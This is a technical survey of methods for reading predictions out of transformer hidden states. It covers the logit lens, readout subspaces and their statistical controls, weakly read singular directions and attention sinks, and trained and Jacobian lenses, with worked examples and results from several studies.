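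In the blog post on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the 30-token subspaces held a larger share than random subspaces. But that share, 5.4 percent, is less than selection alone would produce from 128,000 independent directions. Real token directions are not independent, since related words have similar ones, so selection probably adds less in a real model. Until someone measures the selection effect, the larger share is not evidence about the model's predictions.

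Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, uses a threshold that takes the size of the vocabulary into account. The method subtracts one prompt's hidden state from that of a closely matched prompt and applies the output matrix to the difference. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a token stands out from chance only if its direction holds more of the difference's squared length than

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

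With 128,000 tokens the threshold is about 25/*d*, slightly stricter than the twentyfold figure because the formula is an approximation. For Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, it is 0.89 percent. Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was". At the final word, "delicious" reached 1.9 percent by layer 24. At the word "dog", "fried" ranked first at layer 5 but scored only 0.6 percent, so its rank could be due to chance. A linear probe could still identify the hot dog as food from the state at "dog", so a score below the threshold doesn't show that the information is missing.

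Random subspaces are also weak controls because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. If 10 directions out of 1,000 carry half of the average squared length, a random 10-dimensional subspace would still hold only about 1 percent. Token directions that happen to partly align with those 10 directions would beat the random control for any prompt. Shao and colleagues therefore match their controls for both dimension and average squared length, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* matches the covariance of its random vectors when it edits hidden states.

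### Better controls

One improvement is to take the tokens from another prompt. If the top tokens for a sentence about cooking give nearly the same curve on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the curve has little to do with Rome. The two prompts should end in the same word, because early layers process the current word heavily. Tuomi compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", words such as "literary" and "seminar" appeared at layer 4. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", fragments such as "ers" and "ly" dominated, and words related to the context appeared only at layers 30 to 32.

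Tokens from another prompt don't reproduce the selection effect, however, because nobody chose them for their fit with the state under study. A researcher could reproduce it by applying one random rotation to all the unembedding directions in the vocabulary and repeating every step, including the ranking. The rotation preserves the directions' lengths and the angles between them, so related words stay close together, but it breaks their connection with the hidden states. Any rise that remains comes from selection. This control still ignores the uneven variance of the states, so it complements the matched subspaces.

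A third control uses tokens that are about as common as the candidates. In Xu's experiments, the weakest 5 percent of the output matrix's directions held several times 5 percent of the difference between the two leading tokens, but less than 5 percent of the difference between two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Pairs drawn in proportion to each token's average probability also had a high share. The leading pair's share was higher than theirs in all ten models, but by less than its margin over the uniform pairs. Most of the effect therefore occurs for probable tokens in general, and comparing the leading pair only with uniform pairs would have attributed all of it to the context.

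Held-out prompts remove the selection effect instead of measuring it. For a single question, one could pick the tokens using a paraphrase, such as "The city where you can visit the Colosseum is", and measure the curve on the original. This removes the effect only to the extent that chance alignments differ between the two wordings. With several tasks, one can fit the basis on all but one and test it on the last, as Shao and colleagues do. *Learning to Read Out* picks features of the output matrix on half of its items and tests them on the other half, but notes that both halves share the same answer words, so the split does not test whether a result carries over to new words.

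Shuffling the layers is too weak a test of whether their order matters. Neighbouring layers have similar states because each state contains the previous one, so almost any smooth curve will look remarkable next to a shuffled one. A better test is to shuffle the updates, adding the same vectors to the initial state in random order. The final state then stays the same, and so does the token list if it comes from the last layer. If "Rome" overtakes "Paris" much later in the real model than in most of the reshuffled sums, the order of the layers matters. The intermediate sums serve only as a reference, because each layer's update depends on the ones before it and the model would never reach those states.

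When several measures seem to change at the same layer, a circular-shift test can check whether the coincidence could be due to chance. It shifts each measure's curve along the axis by its own random amount, which keeps the curve's shape but breaks its alignment with the others. *Learning to Read Out* applies this test to six measures of change across training checkpoints. The changes coincided more than chance would predict in three Pythia models (p = 0.005 for two of them and 0.04 for the largest) but not in OLMo-2-7B (p = 0.12). The same test would work across layers, although 32 layers allow few distinct shifts.

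### Long states, common words and duplicate tokens

If a hidden state doubles in length without changing direction, its raw dot products and margins also double. On a plot, the larger margins will look like growing confidence even though the ranking has not changed. Dividing each layer's state by its own length before computing logits removes this effect.

Differences in hidden-state length also distort averages over positions. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that the first token's hidden state at layer 8 had a length of 941, compared with about 45 at other positions. In a text of 100 tokens, the first position would account for about 80 percent of the summed squared length, so a projection share pooled over all positions would mostly describe that state. Leaving out the first position solves this, as does computing the share at each position before averaging.

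Unembedding directions also differ in length, and a long one can put its token at the top of the list even when the state points only weakly towards it. This may be why "fried" came first at layer 5. Yamagiwa and colleagues scale the directions to the same length, which removes this advantage when choosing tokens. *Learning to Read Out* keeps the original lengths in its search for the features behind a margin, but uses only answer pairs in which the longer direction is at most about 1.6 times the length of the shorter.

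Common words cause a different problem. In the middle layers of Phi-2, the logit lens gave similar words for the hot dog and the cold dog, such as "not", "made" and "more". A subspace built from a window over these layers would separate function words. When Tuomi subtracted a matched prompt's state, which cancels what the two prompts have in common, food words appeared from layer 8 on. Subtracting the average state of 100 ordinary English sentences worked less well. In that test, which also added "My grandmother said that" to the beginning of the prompt, "delicious" came first only at layer 24. The choice of baseline can therefore move the apparent onset by many layers.

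A single matched prompt may also differ from the target in unwanted ways. Cold dogs differ from hot dogs in temperature as well as edibility, so Tuomi averaged the differences between "hot dog" and five alternatives, including "angry dog" and "stray dog". At the word "dog" in Pythia-1.4B, this raised the best food word from 18th place to fourth. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best food word rose from 61st to only 21st.

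Near-duplicate tokens are easier to fix. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "Rome" with and without a leading space, and often for different capitalisations. In Tuomi's comparison of the novel and the lecture, the top three tokens on the novel's side at layer 28 were "readers", "Readers" and "reader". A list of five tokens with three spellings of "Rome" and two of "Paris" gives four dimensions, most of which separate spellings rather than cities. The plot may also show a change of leader when the model has only switched spellings. Summing the probabilities of all spellings of a word before ranking avoids this, and averaging their directions gives the word a single axis.

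Duplicates can also leak between a classifier's training and test data. *Learning to Read Out* trained linear probes to recognise word categories from the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix. Of the test words that belonged to the category, 37 percent had a variant in the training data. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy at the end of training from 0.874 to 0.841. For one category, words for relations, accuracy fell to chance (0.5), so the probe had recognised only respellings of words in its training data.

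### Winning against a short list

A margin can favour a token that the model is unlikely to output. Taking the candidates from the model's own rankings prevents this only near the layers where they were chosen. In the random model above, the token that wins at layer 32 typically ranks around 1,700th at layer 8, but it may still score higher than every other candidate there, so a plot of the margins would show it winning.

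Trained models show the same gap at the final layer. *Learning to Read Out* includes several such tasks, among them the verb-agreement test on which Pythia-6.9B never ranked the correct verb first. Guessing between the two tokens would score 50 percent in the middle column.

| Task | Correct token beats its rival | Correct token ranks first overall |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 75% | 0% |
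| Antonyms, after examples in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Repeating the last word of a list | 98% | 1% |
| Continuing a repeated pair of words | 98% | 70% |
| Capitals of countries | 100% | 96% |
| "the" against a comma, after random nouns | 98% | 0% |

The last row is a control whose prompt contains no information about the answer. The model scored "the" above a comma almost every time, which shows only a preference for one token over the other in this kind of prompt. A margin that favours "Rome" over "Paris" could come from the same kind of preference, so it helps to check whether the margin changes sign for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

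The choice of competing tokens also affects which directions seem important. Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, ranked hidden-state coordinates in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct by how much they favoured the correct token over a pool of competitors. Lists based on different pools shared only 24 to 61 percent of their combined entries, while a repeat with the same pool shared at least 95 percent. The top tokens for a distinction can also change when a model is retrained. Tuomi compared five networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found that the top-ten token lists for the same distinction were almost entirely different, with an overlap of 0.08.

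### Checks for a published curve

- The onset stays at about the same layer when the window moves or *k* changes.
- The curve rises above those from randomly rotated vocabularies, with the ranking repeated for each rotation.
- Equally common tokens, and tokens from other prompts that end in the same word, do not produce the same curve.
- The result survives when the tokens come from paraphrases or held-out prompts.
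- Each state is normalised by its own length, and the first position does not dominate any average.
- Different spellings of a word count as one candidate.
- The plot includes the leading candidate's rank in the full vocabulary and the total probability of the list at every layer.
- The margin changes sign when the prompt calls for the other answer.

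## How much of the hidden state lies in the readout directions, and does the rest matter?

The readout directions for a short list of candidate tokens contain very little of the hidden state. In the blog post on two small models, even the directions for the 30 top-ranked tokens accounted for only about 5 percent of the final state's squared length. These directions still matter, because less than one percent of the state can decide which token wins. The rest of the state can matter too, because it affects the logits of other tokens and the length of the state, and later layers can use it.

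### A small share can decide the token

The logit margin between two tokens equals the length of the difference between their unembedding directions, multiplied by the component *c* of the normalised state along that difference. Since the normalised state has length $\sqrt{d}$, this component accounts for a fraction $c^2/d$ of the state's squared length.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that the token directions in Llama-2-70B, where *d* is 8,192, have an average length of 1.52. If two directions of that length are perpendicular, their difference has length 2.15. Ignoring the gain, a margin of 5, which makes one token about 150 times as probable as the other, requires *c* = 5/2.15 = 2.3. *c*² is then about 0.07 percent of the normalized state's squared length, *d*.

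A token needs a larger share of the state's squared length to beat the whole vocabulary. If all 32,000 tokens had random directions of this length, a token would need about 0.7 percent to receive half of the total probability. This is our own idealised calculation, and real token directions are not random, but it shows why a prediction can be confident with a share of only a few percent.

### A few candidates or the whole vocabulary

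The subspaces in the previous sections came from a few tokens. An SVD of the whole output matrix instead gives a single set of perpendicular directions for all prompts. Each direction's singular value measures how far the full logit vector moves when the state moves one unit along that direction.

Wendler and colleagues note that the token directions of Llama-2 span all 8,192 dimensions. Without a cutoff, the readout subspace of the whole vocabulary is therefore the entire space, and every state has a projection share of 100 percent. To measure meaningfully how much of the state the output matrix reads, we have to decide how strongly it must read a direction for that direction to count. Its singular values provide no obvious cutoff. In the ten models that Xu studied, the largest singular value in the weakest 5 percent was within 0.3 percent of the next one up.

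The singular value also weights every token equally, however improbable. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens, half of them nouns and half verbs. Every noun has coordinate 1 on axis 1, and every verb has −1. On axis 2, "cup" has 1, "glass" has −1 and all other tokens have 0. The singular value is 10 for axis 1 and 1.4 for axis 2. Now suppose "cup" and "glass" are the only plausible next words and are equally likely. Moving the state one unit along axis 1 shifts all 100 logits but leaves the two words equally likely. The same move along axis 2 shifts two logits and makes "cup" 7.4 times as probable as "glass".

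### Token energy in Llama-2

Instead of choosing a cut, Wendler and colleagues measured how close a hidden state is to the token directions on average. With *v* for the size of the vocabulary, their token energy *E* is

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t\cos^2(h,w_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(w_s,w_t)}$$

The energy is the average squared cosine between the state and a token direction, divided by the same average between pairs of token directions. An energy of 100 percent means that the state is as aligned with the token directions as a typical token direction is.

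"Do Llamas Work in English?" tests whether Llama-2, which was trained mostly on English text, uses English internally when it works in other languages. Each prompt listed four words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word to translate, such as the French "fleur". The logit lens, applied at the last position, showed three phases across the 80 layers of the 70B model.

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Leading language | Token energy |
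|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, almost uniform | none | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to about 30% |

In the middle phase, the lens favoured "flower" while the state was still far from the token directions in general. Wendler and colleagues infer that these layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, and that the model doesn't first translate into English. On their account, the last ten layers turn the concept into a Chinese word and discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token, which raises the energy.

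The late rise fits this account, but the 20 percent level is hard to interpret because the scale has no baseline for a random direction. For example, if all token directions shared a component that made up 5 percent of their squared length, and were otherwise random, a random state in 8,192 dimensions would have an energy of 22 percent. If only about 0.25 percent of the state's squared length lay along the shared component, its energy would rise to 30 percent without changing any margin.

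Llama-2 may have such a component. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that Llama-2's output matrix has one singular value much larger than the rest, and that its direction largely tracks token frequency. The energy is therefore worth measuring again with that direction removed. The switch from English to Chinese doesn't depend on the energy measurement, since it shows up in the lens's probabilities.

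### The smallest singular directions

The first version of Xu's comparison of strongly and weakly read directions was a different study, titled *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*. It treated the 100 directions with the largest singular values as the readout subspace and tested whether projecting the hidden states of 1,000 texts onto this subspace preserved the distances between those states better than a random projection did. The readout projection did better than random in the middle layers of most models but far worse in the late layers of Pythia-410M, which Xu attributed to a dominant direction that had rotated out of the readout subspace.

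The current version tests how removing a group of directions affects the prediction. Its result undermines the original definition, because the directions with the smallest singular values also carry distinctions that matter for the prediction. A late layer whose states vary mostly outside the top 100 directions may therefore still carry information relevant to the prediction.

The procedure for the current version is as follows:

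1. Fold the gain into the output matrix and remove the part of each logit change that all tokens share.
2. Take the SVD, sort the directions by singular value and divide them into 20 equal bands. In Pythia-1B, the weakest band has 102 of 2,047 directions.
3. Replace the final hidden state's component in one band with its average over 512 calibration texts, keeping the scale of the normalisation fixed.
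4. On 1,024 other texts, compare the effect with that of random changes of the same length.

Xu used seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Removing the weakest band moved the logits less than the random changes did but changed the top token more often. The squared distance between the original and altered logits was 9 to 29 percent of that for the random changes, but the top token changed in 25 to 48 percent of texts, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes.

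The explanation is the same as in the example of "cup" and "glass". As the previous section described, the weakest band separates probable tokens in general, and the leading candidates of a given text a little more. The band's share of the difference between two tokens was 7 to 11 times as large for generally probable pairs as for uniformly drawn ones, and a further 29 to 59 percent larger for the leading pair. On the first few dozen tokens of web text, the band accounted for 18 to 28 percent of the difference between the leading two tokens.

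Two further tests support this explanation. Xu raised the softmax temperature, dividing all logits by a larger constant and so spreading the probability over more tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, removing the weakest band changed the prediction 4 to 10 times as much as a random change did. At a temperature of 8, it changed the prediction only 0.1 to 0.3 times as much as a random change did.

In the other test, Xu paired each text with a second text whose top token was the first text's runner-up, then replaced the first text's component in the weakest band with the second's. The runner-up became the prediction in 48 to 66 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 40 percent for random replacements of equal length. The odds between the two tokens clearly shifted in nine models, but the shift was uncertain in Qwen3-8B.

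The weakest band affects the loss more than its small effect on the logits would suggest, but the strongest band usually matters as much or more in total. Removing the strongest band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in nine of the ten models, compared with 0.17 to 1.23 nats for the weakest. (A nat is the unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and an extra 0.7 nats roughly halves the probability of the correct token.) The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the strongest band raised the loss by 0.60 nats and removing the weakest raised it by 0.79. A researcher who wants to follow close contests between tokens therefore needs both bands.

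### Other uses of the weakly read directions

The directions that the output matrix reads weakly can hold a large share of the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest 5 percent of directions in the output matrix, without the gain folded in, held on average 24 percent of the squared length of the normalised final state. The share was 47 percent in Qwen3-1.7B and 69 percent in Qwen3-8B.

Cancedda had already studied these directions in three Llama-2 models, and called them "dark" because the logit lens is likely to miss them. He found that their main use was in attention sinks, although he had expected them to hold long-range information that would otherwise interfere with predicting the next token. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the current and earlier positions, even when none of them is useful, so models learn to send the spare attention to the first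 token of the text, called an attention sink.

In Llama-2-13B, the feed-forward network of layer 3 writes a very long vector at the first position, almost entirely in the weakly read directions. This vector attracts the attention that heads don't need elsewhere, and it remains until the last few layers erase it.

Cancedda removed groups of singular directions from the hidden states after one layer at a time and measured the loss on 405 English texts. In the early layers, the loss stayed high until he restored the weakest 5 percent of directions. He also tried swapping the removed part between two texts at the same position, which changes the state at every position except the first, where all texts have the same state. With swapping, the loss no longer depended sharply on the weakest directions. The dependence returned when he removed directions at the first position only.

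Many of the other directions could be removed with surprisingly little effect on the loss if the weakest band was kept. Removing 25 percent of the directions after layer 12, all from the weaker part of the spectrum just above that band, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

This seems to conflict with Xu's result, but the experiments test different ways the hidden state affects the output. Cancedda's filters act on layers whose output later attention heads still use. Xu changes the final state, which no attention head uses, so attention sinks can't explain Xu's result. Xu also points out that even in Cancedda's experiments, removing the weakest band at the final layer hurt more than removing a random subspace of the same size.

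Weakly read directions can also act through the length of the state, as described earlier. Xu cites Stolfo and colleagues (2024) on neurons that write into these directions and act partly in this way. Xu's main comparison excludes this route by fixing the normalisation scale. The effect of the weakest band stayed above random when the scale could change as it does in the real model.

The disagreement with HARP, a hallucination detector by Hu and colleagues (2026), is less settled. They report that removing the weakest directions largely preserves the ranking of the top tokens. When Xu repeated the removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the top token stayed first in only 47 percent of texts, compared with 68 percent after random removals of the same length. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, which may explain some of the disagreement.

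### Variation around the predicted token

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) divides the state differently, starting from the token the model eventually predicts. It covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. At every layer, the method first removes the state's projection onto the predicted token's unembedding direction. It then finds the directions along which the remainders vary most across prompts, and calls this group D. The next strongest group is S, and everything left over is F, about 99 percent of the dimensions or more.

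Guda describes D as closest to the prediction and F as furthest from it. The term "proximity" is misleading, because all three groups are perpendicular to the predicted token's direction. In a post about the work, Guda explains that the term refers to the order in which the method extracts the groups, from highest variance to lowest.

A component of the state that is perpendicular to the predicted token's direction can still affect which token wins, because it can change the logits of other tokens. A subspace that contains only the predicted token's direction therefore can't show how close its competitors are. In the example from the first section, "Rome" has the direction (2, 1, 0), "Paris" has (1, 2, 0), and the state is (3, 1, 4). The projection onto "Rome" is (2.8, 1.4, 0), which leaves (0.2, −0.4, 4). If we change only this remainder, to (−0.6, 1.2, 4), the logit of "Rome" stays at 7,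 but that of "Paris" rises from 5 to 7.4 and "Paris" wins.

Across the layers, the predicted token's direction lay on average 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation among prompts. This is close to chance, since in 4,096 dimensions a random direction lies about 89 degrees from any single axis and about 85 degrees from a 30-dimensional subspace. The angles are therefore weak evidence for Guda's interpretation that models keep most of their variation away from the readout. At the final layer, the angle fell to about 73 degrees on questions with one-word answers, which is harder to attribute to chance.

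The interventions are more informative. Guda had ten instruction-tuned models continue 80 story openings. At each step, about 70 percent of the way through the network, Guda applied a fixed random rotation to the part of the hidden state that lies within one group of directions. The rotation changes that part's direction but not its length.

| Rotated directions | Unchanged tokens before the output diverged (mean) | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
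|---|---|---|
| D | 1.2 | 42% |
| S | 5.6 | 9% |
| Strongest part of F | 6.5 | 7% |
| Random | 22.9 | 2% |

Rotating D often made a model comment on the story or give writing advice instead of continuing it. Rotating S usually gave a different continuation of the same kind. The order held for D and S in all ten models, so directions perpendicular to the predicted token matter.

It is less clear that closeness to the prediction explains the order. The random control has the same number of directions as D but isn't matched for how far the rotation moves the state. Since D has the most variance by construction, some of the gap between D and the control may reflect the size of the change. The predicted token's direction is also so far from the main axes that removing it should barely alter them, so D and S would be close to what an ordinary principal component analysis finds. Guda acknowledges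 that the study doesn't test whether a runner-up's direction, or a random one, would give the same order.

The tests on F show that the rest of the state is essential. Shuffling and sign-flipping F's coordinates once, at an early layer, changed the next-token distribution by 2.8 nats on average. Rotating D once changed it by only 0.05 nats, partly because later layers reversed most of the effect. Guda also replaced F at each step with its value from the previous step, and every continuation diverged by the second token. But F is nearly the whole space, so both interventions on it come close to replacing the entire state, and they don't show which part of F matters.

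### What to keep when reducing the rank

Researchers who pool tokens from many prompts have to discard some directions, and they usually drop those with the smallest singular values. Xu tested this rule on the output matrix itself and found that dropping the weakest 20 percent of directions raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than dropping a random 20 percent. The usual rule can therefore be worse than dropping directions at random when the basis is meant to track closely matched candidates.

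Ranking the same directions by their expected effect on the prediction avoids the problem. For a singular direction $v_i$, the score is

$$\kappa_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,\big((u-\mu)\cdot v_i\big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(w_t\cdot v_i)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the average normalised state and the expectation runs over the calibration texts. The squared term measures how far the state departs from its average along the direction. The variance measures how much the tokens differ along it, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. Dropping the 20 percent with the lowest scores raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal did. A method that minimises the error in the logits on real hidden states did better still in most models, so the probability weights are not essential. The mistake is to rank by the output matrix alone, without checking where the states actually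 vary.

A basis built from top-ranked tokens has less of this problem because it leaves out most of the vocabulary. But Jeong and colleagues' method scales the differences between the top token and its 32 closest competitors to the same length, so the 32nd competitor counts as much as the runner-up. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, the runner-up 0.4 and the last competitor 0.0001, the pair formula from the first section gives the runner-up's difference 4,000 times the weight of the last competitor's.

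One could build this into the SVD by multiplying each unscaled difference $w_a-w_b$ by $\sqrt{p_a p_b}$ before stacking them. This is our suggestion, and the evidence for it is limited because Xu measured these effects only at the final hidden state, where only the output matrix is left to apply. At layer 20, a direction with a low score may still matter because of how later layers transform it.

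## Can earlier layers hold the prediction in directions the unembedding does not read?

A hidden state can determine which of two tokens will win while the logit lens shows them exactly tied. This happens when the difference between the tokens lies along a direction that has no effect on the unembedding's output, and a later layer copies that difference into a direction that affects the logits. Before that layer, a subspace built from the stored token directions misses the information. Trained lenses and Jacobian lenses correct for this change of direction, but a trained lens can show a token that the model has not yet computed, and a Jacobian lens can miss information that the model uses.

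### A tie that a later layer breaks

In the room example from the first section, "Rome" has the direction (2, 1, 0) and "Paris" has (1, 2, 0), so neither logit depends on height. Suppose the layer-20 state is (3, 3, 4) for a prompt about the Colosseum and (3, 3, −4) for one about the Eiffel Tower. Ignoring normalisation, each city has a logit of 9 for both prompts.

A later layer adds a quarter of the height to the first coordinate and subtracts the same amount from the second. The Colosseum state becomes (4, 2, 4), which gives "Rome" 10 and "Paris" 8. The Eiffel Tower state becomes (2, 4, −4), which gives "Rome" 8 and "Paris" 10. The height at layer 20 determined the answer, even though the margin between the two logits was zero at that layer.

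Earlier layers of a transformer can hold the prediction in directions the unembedding does not read, as nostalgebraist showed with the example of a network whose hidden states are rotated. Belrose and colleagues looked for signs that directions change between layers in Pythia 12B by comparing how hidden states vary at each layer. After they removed two coordinates with extreme values, the patterns of variation became steadily less similar the further apart the layers were. This makes using the same axes at every layer a poor default, though it doesn't show that any particular concept changes direction.

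### Carrying the candidates back to an earlier layer

Both kinds of lens replace all the layers after layer $\ell$ with a single matrix $M_\ell$. The trained lens also adds a constant vector $b_\ell$. Before normalisation, the score of token *t* is

$$w_t\cdot(M_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)=(M_\ell^\top w_t)\cdot h_\ell+w_t\cdot b_\ell$$

The left side maps the hidden state forward to the last layer. The right side gives the same number by mapping the token's direction back to layer $\ell$, where it becomes $M_\ell^\top w_t$.

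In the example, the matrix that reproduces the later layer is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.25\\0&1&-0.25\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is (1, −1, 0) at the last layer and (1, −1, 0.5) at layer 20. The dot product of the layer 20 difference with (3, 3, 4) is 2, which is the final margin, and its dot product with (3, 3, −4) is −2.

To build a readout subspace for layer 20, we therefore add one step to the procedure from the second section. After taking the differences between token directions, we multiply each by $M_{20}^\top$ before computing the orthonormal basis. Each layer has its own basis, so coordinates at layers 20 and 21 are not comparable, but the margins are. The normalisation must use the length of the transported state $M_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$, not that of $h_\ell$.

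*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) scales each carried-back direction to length one, which is convenient for editing hidden states. Computing a margin, however, requires subtracting one direction from the other before any scaling, as with the original directions.

Carrying directions back can also make unrelated tokens look alike. Suppose two token directions are perpendicular unit vectors, each with a coordinate of 0.3 along the same axis. If the matrix stretches that axis tenfold and leaves the others unchanged, the carried-back directions are only 26 degrees apart. Their difference has no component along the stretched axis, so centring or taking differences removes the problem.

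### The trained lens and its objective

Belrose and colleagues fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens},\ell}\big)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own next-token distribution, and $p_{\text{lens},\ell}$ is the distribution that the logit lens gives for $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$. The model stays frozen. Fitting starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ as zero, which is the plain logit lens. The vector $b_\ell$ can then supply the remaining layers' average contribution, while $A_\ell$ corrects for changes of direction.

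The correction greatly reduces the logit lens's bias toward some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias made the logit lens's average token probabilities differ from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. A lens trained for one layer of Pythia 12B also worked fairly well on neighbouring layers, which suggests that the directions change gradually from layer to layer.

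However, the objective has a weakness because it rewards any map from the state to the final answer. For the prompt "The number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood is", the model may have worked out "heart" but not "four" at some layer. If the two occur together often enough in the fitting text, the lens can learn to map the direction for "heart" to "four". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found that trained lenses tend to skip ahead to the answer in this way on prompts with unstated intermediate steps. A readout subspace carried back through such a lens would place the prediction at too early a layer.

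Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens to match the model's output doesn't reward it for learning anything the model hasn't learned. This is reasonable for the model as a whole, but the lens could still learn to reproduce what later layers do.

They also tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, they erased directions one at a time and measured the effect on the lens's output and the model's. Directions that mattered more to the lens generally mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they replaced part of the state with its value from another text and compared how the two outputs changed. The changes agreed less in early layers, where correcting the logit lens matters most.

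### Three phases in eight models

Lombardo and colleagues used trained lenses to study where predictive information lies rather than which token it favours. They fitted the lenses on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then took an SVD of each lens's correction to the identity. The resulting readout subspace contains the directions of the incoming state on which that correction acts most strongly.

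They then measured the mean cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces of consecutive layers. In all eight models, this similarity rose over the early layers, levelled off, and fell towards the end. To divide the curve into phases, they split it at the middle layer, drew a straight line between the ends of each half, and placed a boundary where each half was furthest from its line.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
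|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the layers | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Similarity of consecutive subspaces | rises | nearly constant | falls |
| Number of directions over which the states spread | grows to a peak | stable | stable |
| Trained lens ranks the final token first | 20% rising to 35% | rises to 56% | still rising |
| Logit lens ranks the final token first | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

The starting figure of 20 percent comes from the paper's summary and its example of two 32-billion-parameter models. The results section gives 28 to 33 percent at layer 1.

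Lombardo and colleagues call the first phase "Seeding Multiplexing" because they think the early layers write several candidates into overlapping directions. In the second, "Hoisting Overriding", one candidate grows stronger relative to the others while the subspace stays the same. In the third, "Focal Convergence", updates up to ten times as large turn that candidate towards its unembedding direction.

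The division into three is partly built into the method, since two boundaries always produce three phases. If the similarity followed a plain parabola, the same procedure would give phases of 25, 50 and 25 percent, not very far from the averages in the table. The way the phases scale with depth is harder to explain with a parabola, which would lengthen all three in proportion if stretched over more layers. In the Qwen2.5 models, each additional layer added 0.89 layers to the middle phase, 0.11 to the first and none to the last. In OLMo2, each added 0.62 to the middle phase, 0.26 to the first and 0.11 to the last.

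A more serious concern is that the SVD covers only the correction $M-I$, not the whole lens, so the readout subspace omits directions that the output matrix already reads correctly. In the example with "Rome" and "Paris", the correction acts only on height, so the subspace would be the height axis. But the margin at layer 20 depends on (1, −1, 0.5), which is mostly horizontal. The similarity score also ignores the size of the correction, so the late descent could occur because the remaining correction is small and its strongest directions are unstable.

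The strongest directions probably don't identify a unique location for the prediction either. Lombardo and colleagues cite earlier work in which lenses trained with a rank of 3 to 10 percent of the number of coordinates matched full ones, and infer that a few singular directions dominate. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) tested this inference on GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. The 64 strongest directions of a full trained correction, about 8 percent of the model's 768 coordinates, accounted for only 59 percent of the correction's total squared singular values. Keeping only those directions raised the lens's KL divergence at the final layer by 54 percent, yet a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7 percent of the full one.

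Very different corrections can therefore give nearly the same predictions. GPT-2 Small is much smaller than the models in the three-phase study, so the size of the effect may differ in those models. Repeating the analysis with lenses trained at low rank would show whether the phases depend on which correction the fitting produces.

Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The logit lens results and the update lengths, which don't depend on the SVD, support a distinct final phase. The claim that the first layers seed the candidates depends mostly on the trained lens.

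### Does a trained lens read a prediction or make one?

After layer 1, the hidden state still contains much information about the current token, and many tokens have a likely successor. For example, "Francisco" often follows "San", and the first piece of a long word often determines the next. A fitted matrix can store these associations by mapping the vector for "San" to a state that scores "Francisco" highly. The constant vector $b_\ell$ can raise some tokens' scores relative to others without using the prompt at all, because it adds the same amount, $(w_a-w_b)\cdot b_\ell$, to the margin for every text. A hit rate of 20 percent at layer 1 is therefore possible even if the first layer has computed very little.

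Comparing the trained lens with the logit lens can't settle this, because the logit lens can't store such associations. A better control would be fitting the same kind of lens to the token vectors before the first layer, where no context is available. If that lens were right at 18 percent of positions, for example, the first layer would account for only two of the 20 points.

It would also help to report results separately for positions where the current token suggests the wrong continuation. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the word "of" alone favours "the", so a prediction of "Rome" at an early layer would be much better evidence that the model has used the context.

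A fitted readout can make better predictions than the model does. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six language models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models. These are random processes that move between unobserved states and emit letters with probabilities that depend on the state. Because the researchers knew each process, they could calculate the correct probabilities for the next letter, and they fitted a lens at each layer to those probabilities. For most combinations of model and process, the lenses came closer to the correct probabilities than the model's own output did.

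Unlike the usual trained lens, theirs was fitted to the truth rather than to the model's output. Still, a linear map could turn information in the hidden states into a prediction the model never made. High accuracy from a fitted lens therefore doesn't by itself show how far the model's own prediction has progressed.

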